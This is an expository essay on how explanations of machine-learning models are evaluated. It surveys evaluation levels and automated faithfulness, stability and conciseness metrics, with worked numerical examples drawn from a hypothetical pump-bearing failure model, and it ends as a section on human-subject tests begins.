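# Evaluating explanations of AI systems: tests with and without people, and metrics fitted to operators, engineers and managers

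## The three levels of evaluation and the problem of different users

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model produced an output, or how the model behaves in general. An explanation is the information a person receives for that purpose, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered most or a short rule. Researchers have invented many ways to generate explanations, but they still disagree about how to tell whether an explanation is good.

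Much of the discussion goes back to the three levels of tests that the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. The levels range from a formula that a computer can calculate to an experiment with professionals doing their own work. They help a researcher decide who should take part in a test, but they do not define a good result when several kinds of people use one system and want different things from it, as is normal in industry.

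### A warning about a bearing

Predictive maintenance illustrates the difficulty well. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with two older strategies, repairing equipment after it fails and replacing parts on a schedule based on averages over many machines. Predictive maintenance tries to determine the condition of each machine from its sensors, so that maintenance happens shortly before it is needed.

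In a hypothetical plant, an electric motor drives a large pump. The motor's shaft turns in bearings that wear out, and a worn bearing can seize and wreck the motor. Sensors record vibration, bearing temperature, motor current and speed. A model uses these readings to compute the probability that a bearing will fail within two weeks, and a warning appears when the probability passes a threshold. An operator then decides, often within minutes, whether to stop the machine. An engineer has to find the fault and repair it. A manager sets the budget for parts and staff, and eventually decides whether the plant keeps the warning system.

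If the screen shows only "71 percent", the operator must choose between losing a day's production and perhaps losing the motor. According to *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of the field, a standard complaint about opaque models is that people find it hard to trust a recommendation that conflicts with expert judgement or carries a large cost, such as shutting down a production line. Developers also cannot easily see whether the model relies on a faulty sensor. Pashami and colleagues hold that the accuracy of the alerts matters much less than what operators do in response to them.

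Several kinds of explanation could accompany the 71 percent. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. If the model's average prediction is 4 percent, the attribution might be 48 percentage points for vibration, 22 for temperature, 5 for motor current and minus 8 for speed, because the pump is running slowly. SHAP, a popular method, uses game theory to calculate these numbers. It treats the inputs as members of coalitions and calculates how much the prediction changes when each one joins. The contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. LIME, also popular, makes many small changes to the readings, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results. The simple model's weights are the attributions. LIME's attributions can be unstable, so two mornings with nearly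 identical readings may yield quite different lists.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, there would have been no warning if vibration had been 3 millimetres per second instead of 7. If x is the set of readings and f the model, the method searches for a new set x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while f(x′) falls in a different class from f(x). These explanations are easy to understand, but they have weaknesses when applied to machines. Many different x′ may change the class, each pointing to a different component, which is little help to someone who wants to know what to replace. Some are physically impossible. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a car with high fuel consumption, where a model could propose keeping the current speed and turning off the engine. They also point out that a change which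 lengthens the predicted life of a part without lengthening its actual life is useless at best and probably harmful.

Both examples so far are *local* explanations, because they concern one output. A *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. On Porto's metro trains, for example, a neural network learned to reproduce the normal readings of the unit that supplies compressed air, and an alarm goes off when its reproduction error grows too large. A second algorithm learns rules that predict the size of that error from the readings. The whole set of rules is a global explanation, while the rule that applied to a particular alarm is a local one. An operator who has to make a decision needs a local explanation first. Global explanations are better suited to catching a model that has learned the wrong thing, such as one that associates failure with cold weather because every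 recorded fault happened to fall in winter.

### Why anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can explain itself or be presented "in understandable terms to a human". They took the core of this definition from a dictionary and conceded that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. The words "to a human" matter because, if interpretability depends on who is trying to understand the system, inspecting the model alone cannot establish it.

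Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers had relied on intuition. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches were reasonable to a point, but neither lets researchers compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, or find out whether all applications have the same needs.

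They argue that people need an explanation when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something that matters. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because it produces a bias of unknown size. When the estimated position of a missile is uncertain, for example, engineers can quantify the error and reason about it.

The bearing model can have both problems. Suppose the plant has records of only nine failures. The 71 percent is uncertain, but a statistician can put an interval around it and the operator can use that interval to plan. Now suppose the developers trained the model to treat every false alarm as equally costly, but this pump cools a furnace that takes three days to restart. An interval around the 71 percent would not show that the model leaves out the cost of the restart, and more data of the same kind would not fix the omission.

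Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations where such gaps arise. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot write down in advance what would count as knowledge. A safety engineer cannot list every way a complex system might fail. Someone who wants to prevent discrimination may hold a notion of fairness too abstract to encode. A system may pursue a stand-in for the real goal, or two goals may compete in ways that people can only settle case by case. Maintenance seems to fit this description well. Pashami and colleagues describe how repairing a wind turbine requires people to coordinate spare parts, transport, staff and the weather forecast, and they doubt that anyone can formalise enough of this context for a machine to do the reasoning.

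An explanation can at most show the effects of the gap to someone who knows what is missing, in this case the operator who knows about the furnace, and the gap itself remains.

Some AI systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They argue that a system needs no explanation if wrong outputs have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and validated it so thoroughly in practice that they trust it despite its imperfections. A new bearing model meets neither condition. After ten years of good warnings, it might meet the second for the decision to stop the pump, but the engineer would still want to know where to look for the fault. One person in a plant can therefore still need an explanation when another no longer does.

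### The three levels

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations on the intended users, doing the real task or a close part of it. In the plant, operators could work through past warnings, some with the explanation and some without, while researchers count how often they stop the right machine. Researchers could also time engineers as they try to locate faults. The test measures the result of the task, such as errors found. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation with one written by a human, so the attribution should be compared with an experienced colleague's account of the same warning. They regard good performance as strong evidence because the test directly measures what the system is for. However, it takes up the time of trained people, who are few and expensive. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise calls this level the most expensive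 and the closest to the human purpose of explanations.

*Human-grounded evaluation* still uses people, often lay volunteers, but simplifies the task. Someone who has never seen a pump could guess from four readings and an attribution whether the model raised a warning, or pick the better of two explanations. Participants are cheaper and easier to find, so samples can be larger. This level suits general questions about explanations, such as which format people understand under severe time pressure. The results apply to the plant only if the simplified task keeps what matters about the real one, and the researcher has to argue for that separately.

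*Functionally-grounded evaluation*, also written "functionality-grounded", uses a formal measure instead of human subjects, as a proxy for the outcome that matters. For example, a program might count how many inputs an explanation mentions, on the theory that people understand short explanations better. Such a test costs almost nothing to run and anyone can repeat it, but the count is meaningful only if the theory is right.

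The line between the two levels that involve people is less clear than their names suggest. Doshi-Velez and Kim count an evaluation as application-grounded even if the experts do only a shortened or partial version of their job, so having an operator judge recorded warnings in a meeting room still belongs to that level.

One rule connects the three levels: "The claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." A developer who reports a shorter list of rules at the same accuracy can rely on a formula. One who claims that operators will make better decisions about stopping machines needs to test this with operators, though Doshi-Velez and Kim accept, at a minimum, human subjects on a closely related task.

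In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 56 percent of the papers, the authors claimed to have tested faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. Only 11 percent included a user study. The language model agreed with a human check on 88 percent of 25 sampled answers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is far too wide to be explained by the language model's errors.

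In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure of 128 papers with human tests out of 18,254, or 0.7 percent. This is probably too low, because they examined only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", and authors can run a user study without mentioning it there. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which they cite, found tests with users in one in five of 300 papers from top conferences.

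A low share of human tests does not in itself break the rule, since a paper that claims only faithfulness can properly rely on a formula alone. Suh and colleagues' more telling finding is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers that used the language of human testing included no tests with people. In the papers that did include them, the participants were often students, or only two or three experts, and many studies simply asked whether an explanation seemed explainable.

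Doshi-Velez and Kim added that a formal proxy, which allows evaluation without people, is most appropriate once somebody has validated it with people. For example, a researcher who presents sparser explanations as an improvement assumes that an earlier experiment found sparse explanations to be better for human readers. They allowed exceptions for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. In the longer term, they hoped for a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Statistical methods could then extract the factors that make one task resemble another. They admitted that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell requires a test in a real application.

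There is good reason for the condition. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment with 200 people that a more correct explanation does not always produce better understanding. Moshkovitz and colleagues want a stricter condition. They regard properties such as stability or sparsity as hypotheses, and argue that before relying on a metric, researchers should check that it predicts how well particular people perform a particular task. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44 percent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 35 percent used quantitative measures. They infer that practitioners ignore the available metrics because nobody has shown that these are relevant to real work. That may be right, but the sample is small, and people who did not know about the metrics would give similar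 answers.

### When three levels become two

Later authors often work with two levels. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on automated metrics. It credits Doshi-Velez and Kim with distinguishing human-grounded from functionality-grounded evaluation, and groups laypeople and experts together on the human side. Baer and colleagues describe all three levels but then use only two, a functional and a human-based one. This matters little for a review that deals only with formulas, since it only needs to separate tests with people from tests without them.

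Tests with humans do not all provide equally strong evidence. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier experiment in which professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases. In the earlier experiment, half the purchases were fraudulent, all errors counted equally, and explanations reportedly improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the actual fraud rate of 15 percent, weighted errors by the money at stake, and let analysts escalate doubtful cases, as they do at work. They found no evidence that the explanations helped.

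Both experiments used the same analysts. A two-level scheme does not distinguish between them, and even the three-level scheme puts experts doing a simplified task in the same category as experts doing something close to the real one. The label "application-grounded" is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A reader still has to check how often the event occurs in the test, what the consequences of an error are and which actions the participant can take. Nearly all machines in the plant are healthy on nearly all days, so an experiment in which half the warnings are genuine would overstate the value of almost any explanation that makes operators more willing to stop the pump.

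### Whose needs a metric should reflect

Doshi-Velez and Kim already suspected that explanation needs vary with the user. They thought these needs might depend on factors including the time available, for example for decisions "during the operation of a plant", and expertise, which affects how people group information and how much sophistication they expect. They offered these as hypotheses for researchers to test.

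In a position paper that includes a broad survey of methods, Pashami and colleagues ask for more specific evaluation metrics, "especially Functionality- and Human-Grounded ones", that capture the needs of different actors according to their competence and goals. The wording again leaves out the application-grounded level, which is odd because the surrounding argument is all about people doing particular jobs.

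The paper describes three of these jobs. Maintenance engineers may need an explanation that relates directly to the installation's technical drawings so they can carry out the recommended work. Managers who weigh the cost of downtime need to know the potential costs and savings. Company lawyers might want information that helps them assess liability if a failure endangers someone. This comparison leaves out operators, though they appear throughout the rest of the paper.

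Users differ in competence as well as in goals. One of the rules that Pashami and colleagues print for wind turbines identifies damage to a generator bearing from two statistics, one describing peaks in power output and the other peaks in a water temperature in the circuit protection, neither of which is measured at the bearing itself. An engineer who knows both the statistics and the turbine may learn something from such a rule, but a technician on site probably will not, even though both want to find the same fault. The manufacturing study *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026) is consistent with this, as developers gave higher and more consistent ratings than workers did.

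The argument that existing explanations fail these users is weaker. Pashami and colleagues write that feature importance, by far the most popular approach, addresses none of the needs they identify in decision support, which are trust, judging severity and planning complex repairs. Yet they report that in a steel-rolling mill, attributions and counterfactuals indicated which features had caused an abnormal state and helped to find the root cause. This is useful to an engineer, though perhaps not to everyone on their list. They also did not test any explanation on engineers, managers and lawyers side by side, so the contrast between the three groups rests on their experience of industrial projects.

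The contrast is still plausible, and it creates a problem for any single score. For example, the attribution that gives vibration 48 of the extra percentage points shows the engineer roughly where to start, but it doesn't give the manager a sum of money. After an accident, a lawyer would want to know when the warning appeared and who saw it. A formula that rates the attribution for brevity or faithfulness gives it the same score in all three cases.

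## How automated scores work

In functionally-grounded evaluation, a program computes a score from a model, one input and an explanation of the model's output for that input. In the plant, these would be the bearing model, this morning's readings and the list of contributions on the operator's screen. The program can score the explanations of a thousand past warnings overnight, and a developer can compare the average scores for SHAP and LIME.

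Developers need a way to compare explanation methods because the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six attribution methods and four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two explanations rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

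Most faithfulness scores follow the same steps, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out in general form. The evaluator chooses a set of comparisons, each pairing the actual input with an altered one. A program runs the model on both inputs and uses a rule to grade how well the change in output agrees with the explanation. It then combines the grades into one number, usually their average. Scores that concern only the explanation itself, such as its length, don't require running the model.

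### Removing inputs in order

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores for image classifiers. For deletion, a program removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the explanation correctly identifies what mattered, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. For insertion, the program starts from a picture with little or no information and adds pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test without people because people tend to judge an explanation by what they would have looked at themselves. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, but it would score badly if compared with an outline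 of the car.

A model expects a value for every input, so "removing" an input means replacing it with a baseline value. For a pixel this might be grey, and for a sensor it might be the normal reading of a healthy machine. Let x⁽⁰⁾ be the original input, x⁽ᵏ⁾ the input after k replacements and n the number of inputs. The area under the deletion curve, with the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

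deletion area = (1/n) × Σₖ₌₁ⁿ ½ [f(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

The formula for insertion is the same, except that x⁽⁰⁾ is the baseline and x⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the k highest-ranked inputs at their actual values.

Suppose a much simplified model computes the pump's risk of failure from vibration v, temperature t and pressure p:

f = 0.10 + 0.40v + 0.20t + 0.20vt

Each reading is scaled from 0, its normal value and the baseline, to 1, the highest value on record. The last term makes vibration and heat together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Pressure is an input, but it doesn't affect the model's output. This morning all three readings are 1, so the risk is 0.90.

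One explanation ranks vibration first, then temperature, then pressure. Setting vibration to 0 lowers the risk from 0.90 to 0.30, setting temperature to 0 as well lowers it to 0.10, and then setting pressure to 0 changes nothing. The curve is therefore 0.90, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10. The averages of neighbouring points are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and their mean, the deletion area, is 0.30. Another explanation ranks pressure first, then temperature, then vibration. Its curve is 0.90, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10, and its area is 0.63. A lower area is better, so the metric correctly favours the first explanation.

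The 0.30 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good result, and they advise comparing explanations with random ones. The three inputs have six possible orders, whose average area is 0.46, and 0.30 is the lowest of the six. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) instead uses a straight line between the first and last points as the baseline. Here the line runs from 0.90 to 0.10 and the area under it is 0.50, so v, t, p does better than the line by 0.20 and p, t, v does worse by 0.13. The paper proves that random orders match the line on average when each input contributes independently of the others. The random average is below 0.50 in the pump model because the model adds an extra 0.20 for vibration and heat together, and removing either one removes all of that 0.20.

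The winning ranking comes from Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output over all the orders in which the inputs could join. Vibration adds 0.40 if it joins before temperature and 0.60 if it joins after. Each case covers half of the orders, so vibration's value is 0.50. Temperature adds 0.20 or 0.40, also in half of the orders each, so its value is 0.30. Pressure always adds 0. The three values sum to 0.80, the difference between this morning's risk and the baseline risk.

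However, ranking inputs by Shapley value does not always give the best area. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three inputs, A, B and C, which raise an output by 3, 2 and 1 on their own. A and B overlap, so together they add less than 5. If the overlap is 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. But once A is in place, B adds only 0.5 while C adds 1, so the insertion area is larger for the order A, C, B than for A, B, C. Hama and colleagues do not regard either measure as mistaken, since each gives interactions a different weight. A method can therefore score worse than another on a deletion test and still describe the model correctly. Nor does the best score show that a method finds the true cause of a fault or helps anyone.

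Insertion can distinguish between explanations that score the same on deletion. The orders v, p, t and t, v, p both have a deletion area of 0.37, but with the same baseline their insertion areas are 0.50 and 0.57, where larger is better. The difference comes from the extra 0.20 for vibration and heat together, which deletion removes as soon as either one goes and insertion restores only when both are back. Hama and colleagues show that without such interactions, an order does equally well on both tests when measured against the straight line. The two scores may also disagree because evaluators use different baselines for them. Petsiuk and colleagues began insertion with a blurred picture but replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused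 maps of important pixels do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. A developer who publishes only one of the two scores may be choosing the one that favors the method.

### Scores that use the size of each contribution

The deletion score depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the inputs. An explanation that assigns 0.79 to vibration and 0.01 to temperature gets the same score as the Shapley values, 0.30, although it would lead an engineer to dismiss temperature.

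The *infidelity* score, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, catches this error. The evaluator chooses a distribution of changes I to the input. For each change, the program compares the drop in output that the contributions φ predict with the drop that actually occurs:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

E is the average over the changes, and φ·I multiplies each contribution by the change in its input and adds up the results. Suppose each change sets a subset of the three sensors to 0, and all subsets are equally likely. When only vibration is set to 0, the Shapley values predict a drop of 0.50, but the actual drop is 0.60. When only temperature is set to 0, they predict 0.30, but the actual drop is 0.40. When both are set to 0, the prediction is exact. The infidelity is 0.005. For the lopsided list with 0.79 and 0.01,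 it is 0.047, more than nine times as high.

The result depends on the changes the evaluator chose, so several methods can each be "optimal" for a different set of changes. If the program removes only one sensor at a time, the best list is 0.60, 0.40 and 0, which adds up to more than the 0.80 to be explained. Yeh and colleagues prove that a particular weighting of the subsets makes the Shapley values optimal. With equal weights, the list with the lowest infidelity in the pump example is 0.525, 0.325 and 0.025, which gives pressure a little credit even though it doesn't affect the model's output.

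*Local fidelity* measures how well a simple surrogate model g, such as LIME's, imitates f near one input. The program samples m inputs zᵢ in the neighbourhood and calculates

local fidelity error = (1/m) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ [f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)]²

If the outputs are classes, evaluators often use the share of cases where the model f and the surrogate g agree. The straight-line approximation of the pump model at this morning's readings is g = −0.10 + 0.60v + 0.40t. When vibration and temperature both fall to 0.9, the model's risk is 0.802 and the surrogate's is 0.800. For a healthy machine, the surrogate returns −0.10, which is not a possible probability. The surrogate can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the width of the neighbourhood. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs, so some evaluators also compare explanations of the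 two models.

*Max-sensitivity* measures how much an explanation changes when the input barely does. If Φ(x) is the explanation for input x and r is a small distance, then

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The program samples inputs within that distance and keeps the largest change it finds, so it may miss the worst case. When vibration falls from 1 to 0.9, the Shapley values move from 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.45 and 0.29, a distance of about 0.05, which an operator would hardly notice. A method whose two main causes swapped places after such a small change in vibration would score much higher and would be hard to trust from one day to the next.

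The simplest scores measure how concise an explanation is. One counts the inputs whose contribution exceeds some small threshold. Another uses entropy, which measures how evenly the explanation spreads its credit:

entropy = −Σⱼ qⱼ log₂ qⱼ, where qⱼ = |φⱼ| / Σₖ |φₖ|

Entropy is 0 bits if one input gets all the credit and 1.58 bits if three inputs share it equally. A lower value is better for all three scores below.

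| Contributions of v, t, p | Deletion area | Infidelity | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| 0.79, 0.01, 0 | 0.30 | 0.047 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.130 | 0.95 |

The lopsided list has the best entropy score because it leaves out most of how the model uses temperature. The list that wrongly gives pressure the most credit has the same entropy as the Shapley values, because entropy measures conciseness and doesn't depend on which sensor gets the credit.

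### When two measures of faithfulness disagree

It is less obvious that two scores for faithfulness can also contradict each other. *Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, which DeYoung and colleagues devised for text, apply to explanations that name a set R of important inputs:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

If an explanation is faithful, removing the inputs it names should lower the model's output (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those inputs should leave the output nearly unchanged (low sufficiency).

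Suppose the pump has two accelerometers, a and b, that measure the same vibration, and the model uses the higher reading: f = 0.10 + 0.60 max(a, b) + 0.20t. With every reading at 1, the risk is again 0.90. An explanation that includes only accelerometer a has a comprehensiveness of 0, because removing a leaves the same vibration reading from b. Its sufficiency is 0.20, where lower is better, because a alone keeps the risk at 0.70. An explanation that includes only temperature has a comprehensiveness of 0.20 and a sufficiency of 0.60. The temperature explanation is therefore more faithful than the accelerometer explanation by comprehensiveness but less faithful by sufficiency.

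Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's ranking in this way. They don't single out one of the three as correct, because they think that requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately leaves open what the explanation claims. An evaluator therefore has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. This seems right for the plant. An engineer who suspects that a single faulty accelerometer set off the alarm wants to know whether that reading was enough on its own, which is what sufficiency measures. If the question is whether the alarm would have stayed silent without the reading, comprehensiveness is the better guide. However, a developer who is free to choose the claim can pick one that gives a flattering score, unless the choice is made before the results are known.

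### Scoring counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation proposes a changed input x′, so its scores assess that change. Suppose the plant's warning appears when the risk reaches 0.60, and a program offers three changes that would have prevented this morning's warning: vibration at 0.45, vibration and temperature both at 0.65, or temperature at 0.20.

*Validity* is the share of proposals that change the model's decision. The three proposals give risks of about 0.57, 0.57 and 0.58, so all are valid. *Distance* measures the size of the change, commonly as the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|xⱼ − x′ⱼ|, or as the straight-line distance, √Σ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)². The ranking of the proposals depends on which formula is used. Lowering vibration alone is the smallest change by the sum, at 0.55 against 0.70 for lowering both readings, but lowering both is smaller by straight-line distance, at 0.49 against 0.55.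 Many evaluators also count the number of inputs changed, which again favours lowering vibration alone.

*Feasibility*, or actionability, is the share of proposals that satisfy a list of constraints. The list might forbid reducing the bearing's age and require each reading to stay within its physical range. The program can check only the listed constraints, and these would still allow an unrealistic combination such as a temperature of 0.20 with a vibration of 1. Evaluators therefore often add a realism score, such as the distance from x′ to the most similar machines on record.

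Programs that generate counterfactuals usually search for ones that are a small distance from the original input. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that scoring the result by the same distance is circular. A good score shows that the search worked, but provides little independent evidence about the explanation's quality.

### Machines that do not exist

The deletion curve for the order p, t, v contains a point where temperature is 0 and vibration is still 1. To calculate it, the program runs the model on inputs describing a machine that shakes violently while its bearing stays cool. A badly worn bearing produces heat, so the plant may never have recorded such a machine. The model still returns 0.50, which goes into the score. The Shapley values also depend on this number, because it is the model's output when vibration is added first.

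If vibration and temperature were equal in every record, a different model that ignores vibration and computes 0.10 + 0.60t + 0.20t² would agree with the first one on all of them, so no test on the plant's data could tell the two apart. For the cool, shaking machine, though, the second model returns 0.10, and removing vibration never changes its output. A faithful explanation should reflect this difference between the models. But the difference appears only in conditions that never occur at the plant, where a model's behaviour is largely an accident of training.

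In image classification, the replacement can create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that an oval patch of real pixels on a plain background may look like a balloon to the classifier, and they chose the blurred background for insertion partly to reduce this effect. A better replacement value does not fully solve the problem. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the values that remove information most effectively also move pictures away from the training data fastest. This affects insertion more than deletion because insertion starts far from any real picture, and an explanation can get a high score just by making the picture resemble the training data again in a few steps.

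The same problem arises with industrial data. *TimeREISE* (2022) applies both scores to signals over time, and its insertion test starts from a signal made up only of mean values. A vibration signal that stays at its mean would indicate a stopped machine or a dead sensor.

### Retraining and realistic replacement

One remedy is to retrain the model after removing inputs. The best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The evaluator uses an explanation method to rank the inputs in every record, replaces the highest-ranked share with an uninformative value, trains a new model on the altered records, and compares its accuracy with the original model's. Because the new model has trained on altered records, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain a loss of accuracy. In the ROAR experiments, accuracy fell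 far more without retraining than with it, which suggests that much of the drop in ordinary deletion tests comes from the unfamiliar inputs.

Retraining takes a lot of computing time. The ROAR experiments repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each level of removal. With the same five repeats, a plant that compared four methods at five levels would have to train 100 models. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes retraining with randomly blacked-out pixels, and questions whether retraining is always necessary given the computing time it takes.

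*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that the test measures the performance of the retrained model instead of the original. Suppose an explanation correctly shows that the bearing model relies on vibration. A new model trained without vibration could learn to use temperature, which rises at the same time, and lose almost no accuracy. The correct explanation would then get a poor score. ROAR also averages over the whole data set, so it can help a developer choose between SHAP and LIME but can't help an operator decide whether to believe the explanation of a single warning.

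A retrained model can also pick up clues from the removal itself. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that the work introducing a later test, ROAD, showed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. In the plant, if the program removes vibration readings mainly from the records of failing machines, a new model can learn that a missing reading indicates a failing machine. ROAD avoids retraining and fills the gaps with estimated values.

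This is a form of in-distribution replacement, in which the program chooses values that could plausibly occur together with the readings that remain. In its strict form, the score uses the average output over all machines that share those readings:

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here X is a machine drawn at random from the plant's data, S is the set of inputs that are kept, and x_S denotes their actual values. Suppose machines with a vibration of 1 have an average temperature of 0.9. Removing the temperature reading now lowers the risk from 0.90 to 0.86, whereas setting it to the baseline lowered it to 0.50. The drop is smaller because the calculation no longer uses a cool machine with strong vibration.

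However, temperature now looks almost irrelevant, although the model gives it real weight, because the vibration reading is enough to estimate what the temperature probably is. Pressure can receive credit even though the model ignores it. If pressure tends to rise in failing pumps, learning that it is high raises the expected risk. The score now reflects both what the model does and how the plant's readings vary together. Sarpong and Commey note that this way of replacing inputs agrees with the simpler one only when the inputs are statistically independent, which is rarely true of sensors on the same machine.

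Realistic replacement also requires enough data to estimate what is realistic. Nine recorded failures are too few to estimate reliably the usual temperature of a pump with a particular combination of vibration, speed and current. A generative model can fill the gaps in images, but *Back to the Baseline* found that this did not resolve the problem. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) requires that the data distribution support an explanation and criticises SHAP for failing this condition, but its own evaluation replaces deleted inputs with random numbers.

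Hama and colleagues use a simpler precaution. In an experiment on house prices in Bangalore, they used another real house as the baseline for each house. The baseline had to differ in at least 12 features so that there was something to explain. From the 20 most similar houses that met this condition, they picked the one with the largest difference in predicted value. Mixtures of two similar houses are less likely to be unrealistic than mixtures of a house and a row of zeros. The plant could similarly use readings from a healthy morning on the same pump at the same speed as its baseline. Some unrealistic mixtures would remain, but the method needs no new model or estimate of a distribution, so it seems a sensible first step for a plant with few failures on record.

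### Forty-one kinds of score

These formulas are a small sample of the more than 400 metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues found for their review. They went through 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a new variant of one. They then sorted the metrics into 41 groups, putting together those that measure the same thing in a similar way. The group of scores that remove inputs in the order an explanation ranks them, such as deletion, has 75 references. The group that includes infidelity has 10, as does the group for retraining.

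They link each group to one or more of seven desiderata, the qualities a good explanation should have. Some groups count towards two desiderata, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 41.

| Desideratum | Meaning | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is short and simple. | 5 |
| Plausibility | It agrees with what people expect. | 12 |
| Coverage | The method can explain every case. | 2 |
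| Fidelity | It shows what the model really relies on. | 18 |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations. | 6 |
| Consistency | Repeating the method on the same case gives the same explanation. | 2 |
| Efficiency | The method is fast and works with many kinds of model. | 1 |

A high number of groups does not mean that researchers can measure a quality well. Fidelity has 18 groups partly because there is no agreed way to measure it, whereas efficiency has one because a clock is enough to measure speed. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues catalogues the metrics but does not test how often they agree in practice. The seven qualities also do not include usefulness for a task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this as a separate dimension, utility, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. It is hard to see how a formula could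 establish that an explanation is useful without involving people.

The seven can also conflict. The plant's screen could show the same list under every warning: vibration 0.50, temperature 0.30, pressure 0. The list would have perfect continuity, because an explanation that never changes has a max-sensitivity of zero. But on a cold morning when vibration is 1 and temperature is only 0.5, the model's risk is 0.70, and the Shapley values are 0.45 for vibration and 0.15 for temperature. The fixed list doubles the contribution of temperature, and its values add up to 0.80 when the risk is only 0.60 above the baseline. The list would have to change with the readings to gain fidelity, and its continuity would then no longer be perfect.

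Within limits, an explanation can become both more stable and more faithful. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over nearby inputs, which smooths out random jumps, and in most cases both sensitivity and infidelity fell. But if a model's behaviour changes abruptly at some level of vibration, a faithful explanation must change abruptly there too, and further smoothing would hide a change the engineer needs to know about.

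Dembinsky and colleagues therefore put fidelity first in most settings, followed by consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They allow that the order may vary with the application, and one reason it would is that each role has different needs. Simply averaging the seven scores would be a mistake, because the fixed list would do very well on five of them without containing any information about the machine in front of the operator. It is short, instant, available for every warning and always the same.

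## Testing explanations on people in simplified tasks

The weakness of the fixed list soon becomes clear when people have to use it, for example to predict which readings will produce a warning. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three tasks for human-grounded evaluation: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output, and working out what would change that output. They argue that the result should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, not on whether the model's prediction was correct.

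### Choosing the better of two explanations

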